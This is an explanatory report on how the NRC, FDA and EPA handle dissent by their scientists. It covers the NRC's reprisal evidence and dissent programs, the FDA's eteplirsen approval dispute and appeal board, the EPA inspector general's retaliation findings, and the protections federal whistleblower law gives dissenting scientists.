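Nobody has measured how often the NRC punishes dissenters. The reviews contain three kinds of evidence: complaints by people who filed dissents, a few checks of official records, and surveys of beliefs across the whole staff. They point to a widespread fear of reprisal and a small number of reported cases, few of which anyone has been able to confirm or rule out.

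In the 2000 audit, 18 employees described 30 instances of what they saw as retaliation or a chilling effect on their careers. About 13 involved actions such as a poor appraisal, a transfer, lost training or an investigation of the person who filed. Most of the rest were complaints about how the case was handled, such as a late decision or a panel that missed the point. The auditors reported these as perceptions and did not establish that any was retaliation.

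The 2010 auditors also compared the available performance appraisals from before and after each non-concurrence. Three filers had received a lower rating in the next period. Nothing in the appraisals linked the lower ratings to the filings, but a manager who was retaliating would be unlikely to put that in writing. The auditors did not report how many ratings fell among colleagues who had not filed, so it is hard to know whether three was unusually high.

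The most thorough study came from the NRC's Office of Enforcement, which runs the program. The agency released it, with redactions, in a second *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The office reviewed two decades of surveys, questioned people who had filed DPOs and non-concurrences, and talked with staff from several offices and the union. It also asked the inspector general, the union, and the personnel, legal and civil rights offices how many complaints of reprisal for raising concerns they had received.

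The agency's offices appeared to have received five complaints of reprisal in three years. That figure could be too high, because one complaint might have reached several offices and been counted more than once, or too low, because other victims might never have complained. The office reviewing the five cases could not find out what had happened in them. The agency also had no specific procedure for investigating this kind of reprisal, although it received about 150 allegations of discrimination a year from the nuclear industry and investigated about 40 of them.

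Surveys show that NRC staff have become less afraid to speak up. The share who thought it was safe to do so rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. The share who believed that people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. Nearly all of this improvement came before 2009. In a separate federal survey in 2017, 69% of NRC respondents said they could raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences, and 17% said they could not.

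Staff were more nervous about the formal procedures than about speaking up in general. The NRC's 2014 post reported that 18% of staff worried that filing a differing professional opinion (DPO) could harm their careers, and 46% were unsure. In 2015, about 15% said they would not use the DPO or non-concurrence process, and roughly four-fifths of them gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. Few of these people had probably ever filed, and a 1994 review found that employees who had used the process were more satisfied with it than those who had not.

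The best evidence on DPO filers comes from very small surveys. In 2014 the NRC reported that it had surveyed the 12 filers who still worked at the agency and that nine had replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight thought the panel had been knowledgeable and impartial, and six had received an award. Because the survey left out everyone who had quit or retired, including anyone the experience had driven away, the results may look more encouraging than they should.

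The same group probably described the bad experiences in the Office of Enforcement's study. Some DPO submitters told the office that managers had moved them to other jobs, excluded them from work or marked down their appraisals. The NRC redacted the numbers, saying they could be used to identify people. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, obtained the missing page. Its percentages suggest nine respondents, with one or two reporting each type of harm. In a later survey, 100% reported a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledged this could have been a single person.

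### Is the program too weak?

Lochbaum, who monitored nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that the NRC tolerated conditions in its own offices that it would not accept at a power plant. The agency defines a chilling effect as occurring when an event, decision or failure to act leads someone to believe that management discourages concerns or will punish people for raising them. If this affects more than an isolated person, the agency calls it a "chilled work environment". The NRC has usually considered that a plant's managers may need to act when 20% or more of employees fear retaliation. In the NRC's surveys of its own staff, about 20% feared retaliation.

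The Office of Enforcement had already concluded that the data did not conclusively show a chilled environment or widespread reprisal. This is defensible on a narrow reading of the definition, because the office lacked evidence about which events had caused the fear. But the office also wrote that, with reprisal, perception is as important as reality, and by that standard Lochbaum has the stronger argument. The NRC would question a plant's managers over such figures, so it should at least question its own managers.

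Some of the comparisons with plants are less exact. In *Chillin' at the NRC* (2015), Lochbaum compared the NRC's 2012 survey with one from Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that the agency kept shut until 2004, partly because of its poor safety culture. At Davis-Besse, 70% of workers felt free to raise concerns with management, while 69% of NRC staff were willing to use the formal dissent procedures. These questions differ, since someone can be comfortable talking to a manager but reluctant to file a formal dissent. Lochbaum also counted people who were unsure whether truth could travel up the chain of command as believing that it could not.

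The agency responded to the criticism in its 2020 revision of the non-concurrence directive. According to the NRC, the revision drew on the follow-up to the reprisal study and put an executive above the document's signer in charge of responding to a non-concurrence. The study had also suggested a general policy against reprisal for raising concerns and a panel to review personnel actions before managers took them. Several members of the group that discussed these ideas thought them unnecessary or inappropriate.

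### Does dissent cost too much?

Harrison's project collected more than 400 concerns about differing professional opinions and non-concurrences from interviews, written comments and earlier reviews. People who had filed mostly doubted that the processes were effective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly thought they were inefficient. Harrison called this the project's biggest challenge, since the agency wanted better reviews that took fewer hours.

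Most of the project's 20 recommendations were meant to save time after a filing, not to make filing harder. Under them, a decision-maker could skip the panel if the issue was old and there was nothing new to add, or appoint fewer than three members. Harrison expected the greatest benefit from an ombudsman or someone similar, who could calm disputes early and ask everyone afterwards how the process had gone. The FDA, NASA and the drug company Pfizer already had one.

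The fullest recent argument for resolving differing professional opinions (DPOs) faster comes from a June 2025 workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants new reactors licensed more efficiently. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, reported in October that participants thought DPOs could drag on for years and distract staff from more important safety work. Some blamed managers who lacked the technical knowledge to settle an argument. Lutz and Cole recommended narrowing each dispute at the start, finding ways to end it without escalation, and matching the effort to the safety significance of the issue. They suggested as a model an existing NRC process that lets inspectors drop questions of very low safety significance, provided they record why.

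The participants did not want to abolish the program. One former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it, and others noted that some filers only wanted the agency to record their view. But most participants had been commissioners or managers, and only one was listed as an engineer, so the report reflects the experience of deciding a DPO more than that of filing one. One of its proposals, that the filer should confirm a summary of the concern, was already part of the DPO process.

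Lutz and Cole gave no figures for the hours spent on DPOs or the licenses delayed. Harrison had recommended in 2018 that the agency start tracking the hours. Without such figures, the evidence that dissent slows licensing is mainly anecdotal, though some of the anecdotes come from people who ran the agency. A DPO mainly takes up staff time, since the disputed position stays in force. A non-concurrence is more likely to delay a license.

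### Since the 2025 reforms

The shorter deadlines of March 2026 address the managers' complaint more directly than the dissenters' complaint. The two trial cases that the NRC reported were quick, but speed alone is not evidence that the reviewers understood the objections or that the employees would file again.

The NRC's wider reforms have given staff more to disagree about. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the changes under Executive Order 14300 involve 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with a system based on fixed thresholds, which a health physicist at the agency might well think are too high.

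Employees may have become less willing to file DPOs. The NRC ranked first among comparable federal agencies as a place to work between 2007 and 2010, but 23rd out of 26 in 2023, and participants in the 2025 workshop worried about the loss of experienced specialists. Filers told the auditors in 2000 that employees close to retirement were more willing to risk filing a DPO. If many of those people have left, a low count in 2026 could reflect who remains at the agency as much as the quality of its decisions. Kaptur and Murray's September letter gave the NRC 15 days to hand over the dissents on the new rules. Those dissents would be much better evidence than the count.

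## Scientific disputes at the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency

An NRC panel examines the science behind a dissent, whereas the FDA's final appeal covers only how managers handled the dispute, and EPA leaves most disagreements to the managers responsible for the work. Difficult public disputes tested both the FDA's and EPA's approaches. In 2016, a senior FDA official tried to stop the approval of a drug for muscular dystrophy. At EPA, five scientists who assessed new chemicals accused managers of retaliating against them from 2019 onward.

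### How the FDA handles a dispute

The FDA's rules for scientific disputes are in a staff manual guide that is still in force (FDA, 2009). The agency has separate centers for drugs, biologics (such as vaccines), medical devices and other products. Each center must have its own written procedure, and if a dispute is not settled at a lower level, the center director must rule on it in writing.

An individual, a group or a whole office, even one from a different center, can bring a dispute. The dispute must be about science and serious enough to significantly affect public health. Disputes about personnel, enforcement policy or writing regulations do not qualify. Work on the product normally continues during the dispute. The center director can postpone a decision only if the dispute raises substantial questions about a significant risk to public health and the delay would do no harm.

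*Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) describes the drug center's two formal routes for dissent in 2016. Under the first, a dissenter wrote a statement for the manager one level above whoever had made the decision, and could then appeal upward as far as the center director. The second was called differing professional opinions, like the NRC's program, and used a similar panel. The panel typically included a specialist in the subject, someone from the dissenter's list and, if possible, an expert from outside the FDA. But the center director and the center's ombudsman decided whether a dispute deserved a panel, and the panel only advised the director. A dissenter who disagreed with the director therefore needed the director's agreement to get a panel.

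The dissenter has 10 days after the director's written ruling to appeal to the commissioner's office. A standing board chaired by the chief scientist has 60 days to review the case. Its members include the centers' ombudsmen, but anyone from the center in dispute is recused. The commissioner should decide by day 90.

The board checks whether the center followed its own procedures and considered all the relevant evidence, and whether the dissenter could raise concerns at every appropriate level. If so, the director's decision stands. If not, the commissioner can send the dispute back to the same director. According to one sentence in the guide, the commissioner makes a final decision about "the issue under dispute", but the detailed steps cover only these procedural points.

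### The evidence on eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Mutations in one gene leave their muscles with almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells from the strain of contracting. The boys gradually lose their physical abilities and die of respiratory or heart failure, some in their teens. Few live past their thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen, sold as Exondys 51, to make muscle cells skip a section of the gene's instructions and produce a shortened but partly working form of dystrophin. The drug suits about 13% of patients.

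The FDA considered Sarepta's drug for accelerated approval, which allows the agency to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The effect must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and the company must normally study the drug further to confirm that benefit. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely" precisely. Both sides at the FDA agreed that dystrophin was a suitable surrogate but disagreed about whether the drug produced enough of it.

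The first trial had only 12 patients. Eight took the drug and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, and then all 12 took it. The drug had no demonstrable effect on how far they could walk in six minutes. After about three and a half years, they were doing no better or worse than comparable patients outside the trial.

A 2013 article and a company press release claimed a remarkable rise in dystrophin, which raised great hopes among families. At the FDA's request, three pathologists re-examined the images without knowing which samples came from treated patients. They found an increase at the lower dose but none at the higher one.

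Later measurements used two methods. Immunohistochemistry stains a slice of muscle and counts every fiber that shows any dystrophin. A Western blot measures how much dystrophin the muscle contains.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Stained fibers, week 180 of the first trial | 17.4% of fibers positive, against 1.1% in the baseline samples |
| Western blot, week 180 of the first trial | Average level of 0.93% of normal |
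| Western blot, week 48 of a second trial | Average rise of 0.22% to 0.32% of normal |

The week 180 figures had a weak baseline. Only three patients still had usable samples from before treatment, so Sarepta added samples from six boys outside the trial, and all the baseline samples came from a different muscle than the week 180 samples. The second trial compared the same muscle in each patient before and after treatment, and both sides accepted its result. The rise was statistically significant, but it amounted to about 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level. Only one of the 12 patients with usable results gained more than 1%.

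### The reviewers and the center director

The review team unanimously opposed approval. In April 2016 an outside advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, and three of the six votes in favor came from its consumer and patient representatives.

Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the drug, agreed with the team. He accepted that a tiny increase in dystrophin might benefit a few patients, but thought this possibility fell well short of "reasonably likely". According to the Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he concluded that levels of 10% or more were needed to change the course of the disease. He also thought the dose was probably too low. Much higher doses had a much larger effect in animals, and the team wanted Sarepta to test at least 200 milligrams per kilogram a week instead of 30 or 50. Unger warned that approval would suggest that political pressure,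 rather than science, guided FDA decisions.

Janet Woodcock, the director of the drug center, rejected the 10% threshold. She argued that earlier studies linking dystrophin levels to symptoms were too unreliable to establish a minimum, and that any amount between undetectable and 10% was likely to matter. She told the advisory committee that the FDA worked hard to avoid approving useless drugs but gave little thought to the opposite mistake of rejecting a drug that works, which harms patients with fatal diseases.

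This is a serious argument about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and accelerated approval exists partly because of it. Some of her other reasons had little to do with the data. She told the review board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and would otherwise lack the money to study eteplirsen and similar drugs, which may be a reason to want an approval but is not evidence that the drug works.

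Woodcock had been leaning toward approval since 2014. She took the reviewers to between six and 12 meetings with patient groups, and according to Unger, she made clear on May 4, 2016, before seeing their draft reviews, that she intended to approve the drug. In June she told Sarepta to expect approval within four business days if the second trial showed a meaningful increase in dystrophin. The result disappointed her, and the four days passed without an approval, but in July she decided to approve the drug.

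### An appeal without a scientific review

Unger appealed on July 18 and explicitly asked for a review of the science, which neither of the drug center's own dispute procedures had given him. The first did not fit a disagreement with Woodcock, the center director. He and Woodcock agreed to skip the second, the advisory panel, because it could take another 50 business days and she had already made up her mind.

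Luciana Borio, then the FDA's acting chief scientist, sent the board's findings to Commissioner Robert Califf three weeks later. The board concluded that Unger had an adequate opportunity to make his case and that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence. It did not recommend sending the dispute back to Woodcock because it thought that would be futile.

The board was much more critical of how Woodcock had run the review. It found her early and extensive involvement "troubling" and feared that it had discouraged scientific debate. One reviewer, who spoke to the board anonymously and knew the research on dystrophin levels very well, found new arguments in her draft decision but did not comment on them, believing that she had already decided. This casts some doubt on the finding that she considered all the relevant evidence, since one of the people best placed to criticize her reading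 of it had stayed quiet. The board also said that Unger got the chance to be heard partly because of his own perseverance and confidence, which a junior reviewer might not have had.

Although its role was limited to procedure, the board pointed out that Unger would go through the whole process without getting a formal scientific review at any level. It urged Califf to review the science himself or to convene a panel of experts, including some from other FDA centers. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support accelerated approval.

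Califf decided on September 16, 60 days after the appeal. He chose to "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority", according to Lincoln Daily News, and found no reason to think that patients or other outside pressures had unduly influenced her. The Pink Sheet reported that he believed he had no more technical expertise than the people already involved. In BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016), he said he did not think a political appointee "should be delving into individual product decisions".

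That is a good reason for a commissioner not to settle a scientific dispute alone, but a much weaker one for declining to convene experts. The board had suggested a panel precisely because of the public and political pressure around the drug.

The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19 and released Califf's report the same day, according to Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction*. In the report, Califf called for the retraction of the 2013 article. The published approval file also contains Borio's memo and Unger's 27-page appeal, so outsiders can follow the argument in unusual detail.

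### What later evidence shows

Califf wrote that the serious shortcomings in eteplirsen's development should not set a broad precedent. Unger had warned him, in an email that CQ Roll Call quoted, that the FDA might in future approve drugs for rare diseases solely on a center director's opinion.

The same issue soon arose with golodirsen, a similar Sarepta drug for patients with different mutations. Unger objected to approving it on the same surrogate and also raised concerns about infections and kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein of the FDA's Office of New Drugs ruled in its favor, according to the Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. The FDA approved golodirsen in 2019. Companies have a separate appeals process that can address the scientific dispute itself, so Sarepta could get a ruling on the science that was unavailable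 to Unger, an FDA office director.

Evidence on whether eteplirsen helps patients is still weak. McDonald (2021) reported that walking ability seemed to decline more slowly in the second trial's patients than in similar patients outside the trial. But the researchers chose these comparisons after the fact, and the two groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the drug.

In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, examined 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three, including eteplirsen. The FDA had approved all three despite objections from its reviewers, its advisory committees or both. The other two drugs, for Alzheimer's disease and preterm birth, are now off the market. Investigators picked 10 of the 24 drugs after interviewees had raised concerns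 about them, so three out of 24 is not a reliable estimate of how often such problems occur. The investigators did not judge whether the FDA's decisions were right.

BioPharma Dive (2025) reported that the FDA required Sarepta to study only whether higher doses of eteplirsen work better, not whether the drug slows the disease overall. DataLookout's *A Study to Compare Safety and Efficacy of High Doses of Eteplirsen* tracks the trial's public registration. The trial started in July 2020 with a completion date of October 2024, and finished in September 2026. It enrolled 160 participants and compared weekly doses of 30, 100 and 200 milligrams per kilogram. Reviewers had wanted the highest of these doses as a minimum in 2016.

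The registration shows no results yet. Better results at the higher doses would support the reviewers' complaint about the dose. But the trial has no placebo group, so if all three groups do equally well, it will be hard to tell whether every dose works or none does.

Golodirsen and a third drug of the same type, casimersen, missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial in 2025. This weakens the case for using small rises in dystrophin as a surrogate, although it does not prove that eteplirsen is ineffective. The FDA nevertheless agreed in June 2026 to consider golodirsen and casimersen for full approval, according to NeurologyLive (2026). Sarepta still listed eteplirsen under accelerated approval in mid-2026, almost 10 years after the dispute.

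### The FDA's procedure since 2025

FDA (2025) kept the 2009 appeal process in its guide to carrying out the order on gold standard science. The principal deputy commissioner, a senior appointee, oversees the new system with help from the Office of Scientific Integrity.

The guide also created a channel for concerns that no existing procedure covers. An employee can report such a concern anonymously, and the integrity office first tries to settle it informally. If that fails, the employee can ask for a panel of three FDA staff members with no personal or professional interest in the outcome. The panel recommends a remedy in writing, and the commissioner makes the final decision.

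Oddly, a concern that has no procedure of its own can go to a panel that proposes a remedy, while a dispute like Unger's over whether a drug works still goes to a board that examines only how the decision was made.

Employees could plausibly use the new channel to report conflicts of interest, since avoiding them is one of the order's nine tenets. In July 2026, FDA staff raised concerns about such conflicts internally before a panel meeting on peptides, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. Employees also do not need a supervisor's approval to publish scientific views that differ from the agency's, if they follow the FDA's review process and present the views as their own. Laws protecting companies' confidential data still apply, which limits how useful this option is to someone reviewing an unapproved drug.

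The FDA officials who would rule on a dispute have changed often. In September 2026, the agency named permanent directors for its drug and biologics centers after almost two years of turnover in its top ranks (Jensen, 2026, *FDA gains ‘continuity’ as Mikhail, Davis named permanent CBER, CDER leaders*). Sara Brenner, the acting commissioner, now makes the final decision on an appeal (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). An acting commissioner may be even more reluctant than Califf was to overrule a center director.

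### The new-chemicals cases at EPA

Companies must notify EPA before they make or import a new chemical, and agency scientists assess its risks. Five of these scientists said managers had pressed them to make chemicals look safer than they were. Lerner (2024), in *EPA Scientists Said They Were Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals*, reported that managers encouraged the scientists to delete evidence of cancer, miscarriage and neurological problems from their assessments. The scientists said managers sometimes deleted it themselves.

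*Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* (Borst, 2024) reports that managers told the scientists they were too "conservative" in judging risks. Some of these disagreements may have been honest, since experts can differ on what tumors in rats at a high dose mean for a factory worker who inhales much less. A manager who disagrees can add a second opinion to the assessment. Deleting the scientist's opinion is much harder to defend, because the official who decides whether to allow the chemical may never learn that a specialist saw a cancer risk.

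EPA published its recommended steps for handling differing scientific opinions only in October 2020, after many of the events in the complaints. Before that, scientists had only the 2012 integrity policy. The 2020 steps, which include setting out both views for the decision maker, were meant to prevent such events, but scientists using them would still have depended heavily on the managers they were complaining about.

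The scientists also objected directly to their managers, and some alleged harassment. One filed a union grievance in November 2020. In June and August 2021, PEER took the scientists' complaints to the EPA inspector general's hotline.

By then managers had already acted against some of the scientists, who received poor performance reviews. Three lost their positions in the new chemicals division and had to take jobs elsewhere in the agency. In one case, the inspector general's office investigated six alleged acts of retaliation, five in 2019 and 2020 and one in 2022 (EPA OIG, 2024). In another, it investigated seven alleged acts, including three that followed the hotline complaints (EPA OIG, 2024).

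### What the inspector general found

In September 2024 the EPA Office of Inspector General issued a separate report on each scientist. It found that officials had retaliated against three of the five for expressing differing scientific opinions, in violation of the 2012 policy. Lerner named them as Martin Phillips, Sarah Gallagher and William Irwin. In one case, the retaliation also violated the Whistleblower Protection Act.

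Timing was an important part of the evidence. Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds* reports that the investigators reasoned that three of the managers' actions came soon enough after the dissent or protected activity for a reasonable person to see a connection.

One respondent to a draft report objected that EPA's guidance on differing opinions did not yet exist at the time of a disputed performance rating. EPA OIG (2024) amended parts of the report but did not change its conclusions. The lack of guidance hardly excuses punishing someone for a scientific disagreement, though it might excuse a manager for not knowing how to settle one.

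The five reports were about retaliation, so they could not show whether the scientists had been right about particular chemicals, and a finding in a scientist's favor did not restore a deleted cancer warning.

### What followed at EPA

Michal Freedhoff, who headed the chemical safety office, told staff that all its managers would receive refresher training on scientific integrity and whistleblower law, according to Truthout. The office was also reviewing the reports to see whether it needed to do more. Training may help managers who did not know the rules, but it does little for scientists whose careers have already suffered. The first alleged acts of retaliation had occurred about five years earlier.

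EPA blamed the first Trump administration, whose political leaders had put intense pressure on managers and scientists to approve new chemicals faster. This probably explains much of the alleged retaliation in the two cases above, most of which happened in 2019 and 2020. But four of the 13 alleged acts dated from 2022, under President Biden.

EPA put its 2012 scientific integrity policy back on its website on August 21, 2025, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, and the policy was still in effect at the start of 2026. EPA managers had violated this policy in the new-chemicals cases. It still forbids retaliation for differing opinions, but the experience of the scientists in those cases suggests that the ban alone does not prevent retaliation.

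EPA also replaced its independent research office in 2025 with a unit inside the administrator's office, according to Graham (2026), in *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*. The chemical assessors worked elsewhere, so the change would not have affected them directly. But EPA's recommended steps allow a divided team to call in other experts, and a separate research office was an obvious place to find them. Scientists who answer to the administrator's office may find it harder to contradict a program the administrator wants to speed up.

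### Who decided, what the public saw and what dissent cost

In both agencies, managers decided disputes in which they had taken a side. Woodcock ruled on Unger's objection to her own view, and EPA managers decided what stayed in the assessments they were disputing with their scientists. Unger, however, could force the head of his agency to respond, and he was a senior official whose own supervisor agreed with him. The EPA scientists had less power because their managers controlled their work and could reassign them.

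The public learned far more about the disputed science at the FDA than at the EPA. Anyone can compare Unger's figures with Woodcock's reasons and form a view. At the EPA, the main public record consists of heavily redacted reports about personnel decisions. Readers can learn from them that officials had punished a scientist, but not whether the chemicals were dangerous.

Harm to dissenters is clearer at EPA, where investigators confirmed retaliation in three cases. No one found retaliation in the eteplirsen dispute, and Unger was still running his office when he objected to golodirsen. But the anonymous reviewer told the FDA board that at least two members of the team had left or were leaving after pressure from inside and outside the agency. Lincoln Daily News reported that the lead reviewer, Ronald Farkas, had recently quit.

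### Can an appeal about procedure correct a scientific error?

Review by the FDA's board can correct an error caused by a faulty procedure. If a center director had never seen a study showing liver damage, or had refused to hear the statistician who analyzed it, the board could catch the omission. The commissioner could then return the case to the director, who might change the decision after reading the study.

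A procedural appeal cannot correct a mistaken judgment by someone who has heard all the arguments. Woodcock knew the case against eteplirsen thoroughly, which made her decision harder to overturn on appeal, whether or not it was right. Even a successful appeal would only have sent the question back to her.

One reason for the limit is that the ombudsmen on the board are not experts on muscle biopsies. Another is that a commissioner who regularly overruled career scientists on individual drugs would give companies and politicians an obvious person to lobby. These reasons affect who should review the science, but they don't rule out a review. Independent specialists could examine the disputed evidence and publish their advice, as the board recommended to Califf, while the center director remained responsible for the final decision.

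The FDA already has a council that might do this for accelerated approvals. In 2022, Congress required the agency to create the council, made up of senior officials from across the FDA, to keep its use of the pathway consistent. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA define when its staff must ask the council for advice on a drug, but the FDA did not agree to do so.

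## What the law protects when a federal scientist dissents

EPA's inspector general found that officials had retaliated against three scientists for differing scientific opinions, but that only one case violated the Whistleblower Protection Act. The act protects reports of wrongdoing or danger. A scientist who only thinks a colleague has misread the data usually has to rely on agency policy, which is much harder to enforce.

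### What counts as a protected disclosure

The Merit Systems Protection Board, the tribunal that hears federal employees' appeals, quotes the central ban in MSPB's *Prohibited Personnel Practice 8*. A manager may not "take or fail to take" a personnel action because of a protected disclosure, so a withheld promotion counts as well as a demotion. The employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure is evidence of at least one of these:

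- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of funds
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The House Whistleblower Office's *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing* explains that the employee can tell a co-worker, the inspector general, Congress or the press. Going to the press is riskier, because the act does not protect the release of information that a statute or an executive order keeps secret. An agency cannot widen that exception through its own regulations. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about plans to take marshals off some flights, because only an agency regulation had forbidden the disclosure.

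Under the *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012*, an employee no longer loses protection for telling only a supervisor, repeating something already known, having a selfish motive, or not putting the disclosure in writing.

The 2012 act also defines reasonable belief. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer, knowing the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The employee does not have to be right. The inspector who calculated three hours of battery life could still be protected if the calculation had relied on a test report that later proved faulty, but probably not if a correction to the report had been in the same file.

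A danger must be more than a remote possibility. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears many appeals from the Board, considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen, and how serious it would be.

### Why disagreement with a lawful policy falls outside

The 2012 act does not protect communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes they reveal one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. The inspector who accepts the four-hour figure but wants the NRC to require eight hours is therefore unprotected, even if the argument for eight is good.

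The leading decision predates this wording. John White, a civilian education official at an Air Force base, said that new standards for the colleges teaching there were too burdensome, and he lost his post. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), the Federal Circuit held that the Board had been too quick to protect him, since the act was not meant as a weapon in arguments over policy. When the case returned in 2004, the court ruled that a lawful policy amounts to gross mismanagement only if the error is so serious that reasonable people could not debate it.

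This standard is very hard for scientists to meet because what they dispute is usually debatable. The 1999 decision also presumed that officials do their duty unless the employee had almost unanswerable proof to the contrary. Congress softened that requirement, and since 2012 substantial evidence has been enough to rebut the presumption.

The law usually does not protect a purely technical objection, such as the claim that a colleague's model fits the data badly. Although such an objection is not really about policy, an honest mistake is not among the kinds of wrongdoing the law lists.

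A separate clause of the law forbids reprisal against employees for giving information to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. The Board has held that this protection applies even if the information does not reveal wrongdoing. Since 2017 the clause has also covered other agency offices responsible for internal investigation or review. A scientific integrity office that investigates complaints arguably qualifies, but it is less clear that a panel examining a single technical question does.

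### The 2012 provision on censorship

According to a Senate committee report quoted in Cause of Action's *From MSPB Watch, an insight into the WPEA*, the committee had heard that agencies were discouraging or punishing federal employees for disclosing improper censorship of research. Section 110 of the 2012 act protects such a disclosure if it meets these conditions:

1. The employee reasonably believes that the information is evidence of an effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information".
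2. The employee reasonably believes that the censorship is, or will cause, a violation of law, rule or regulation, or one of the other listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger.
3. No law specifically prohibits the disclosure, and no executive order requires the information to be classified. This condition falls away if the employee reports to the Special Counsel, an inspector general or another official whom the agency head has designated.

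The second condition means that section 110 added little, because employees could already make a protected disclosure about censorship that broke the law or endangered the public. The section mainly removed doubt about whether a report of suppressed science could qualify.

Two versions of the battery dispute show the limits of what the law protects. In the first, a manager orders the change from three hours to four to meet the license deadline, and the inspector sends the inspector general the emails that prove it. The law protects this disclosure because changing a result to meet a deadline is a distortion of analysis, and an observer could reasonably conclude that a plant whose pumps may stop an hour early is a specific danger to the public.

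In the second version, the inspector objects only to the assumption about aging, in a careful memo to the same inspector general. Nobody has distorted or suppressed anything, so section 110 does not apply. The inspector might still argue that the error creates a substantial danger, but that argument is weak if competent engineers disagree about aging and the plant has a second source of power. The law protects going to the inspector general, but it probably would not protect sending the same memo only to a supervisor.

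Censorship with no serious consequence also fails the test. If a manager deleted an unwelcome chart from a historical study of battery prices, the inspector could prove suppression and still not have made a protected disclosure, unless the deletion broke a rule.

### When a breach of policy counts as a violation

Whether that exception applies can depend on whether an agency document is a "rule", a word the Board has read broadly. In *Rusin v. Department of the Treasury* (2002), it accepted that breaching an agency's internal purchasing procedures could count as violating a rule. There is a good argument that a mandatory sentence in a scientific integrity policy is also a rule, particularly if it requires named people to do or avoid something specific.

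The Energy Department bans the suppression of alternative scientific opinions, so a manager who suppresses one has probably violated a rule. EPA's steps for handling differing opinions are only recommendations, and skipping one is not clearly a violation. The gold standard order's clauses on dissent have the same weakness.

The House Whistleblower Office is more cautious, advising that a report of an integrity policy breach is protected only if the underlying misconduct is as severe as the statute requires. This is right for mismanagement and waste, which must be "gross", and for danger, which must be "substantial". It seems too strict for violations, because in 2012 Congress changed "a violation" to "any violation" in the relevant clauses. Still, a judge may decide that the policy is only guidance, so a scientist would be wise to report the breach's likely consequences as well as the breach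 itself.

### From complaint to ruling

An employee who suffers reprisal for a protected disclosure normally takes these steps:

1. The employee files a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel.
2. The office can investigate, press the agency to reverse the action, ask the Board to suspend it temporarily, or bring a case before the Board.
3. If the office closes the complaint, or 120 days pass without a promise to act, the employee can take the case to the Board alone.
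4. An administrative judge hears the evidence and issues a decision, which either side can ask the Board's members to review.
5. The employee can then appeal to a federal court of appeals, usually within 60 days.

If the agency fires or demotes a career employee, the employee can usually skip the first three steps and raise the reprisal in an ordinary appeal to the Board.

The burden of proof favors the employee more than in most employment disputes. The employee must show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the personnel action, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Showing that the manager knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterwards can be enough. The agency then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. The Board weighs the strength of the agency's reasons, the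 officials' motive to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle.

An employee who wins can get the job back, with lost pay and compensatory damages. The Board can also punish the manager, with penalties that range from a reprimand to removal and a ban of up to five years from federal employment, but these remedies do not correct the science. Separately, the Special Counsel can require an agency head to investigate a disclosure and report on it, but only if there is a substantial likelihood of the same kinds of wrongdoing.

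Some scientists can also seek protection under environmental laws with their own bans on retaliation, which the Labor Department's workplace safety agency administers. The House Whistleblower Office lists the Clean Air Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act and two hazardous waste laws among them. The equivalent nuclear safety law nominally covers NRC and Energy Department employees, but recent court decisions prevent them from using it against their own agencies.

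### Speech that is part of the job

The Constitution gives little protection to a scientist who objects in an internal memo. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, had alleged retaliation after he wrote to supervisors that a sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant contained serious misrepresentations. A toxicologist's assessment of a chemical and an inspector's report almost certainly fall under the same rule.

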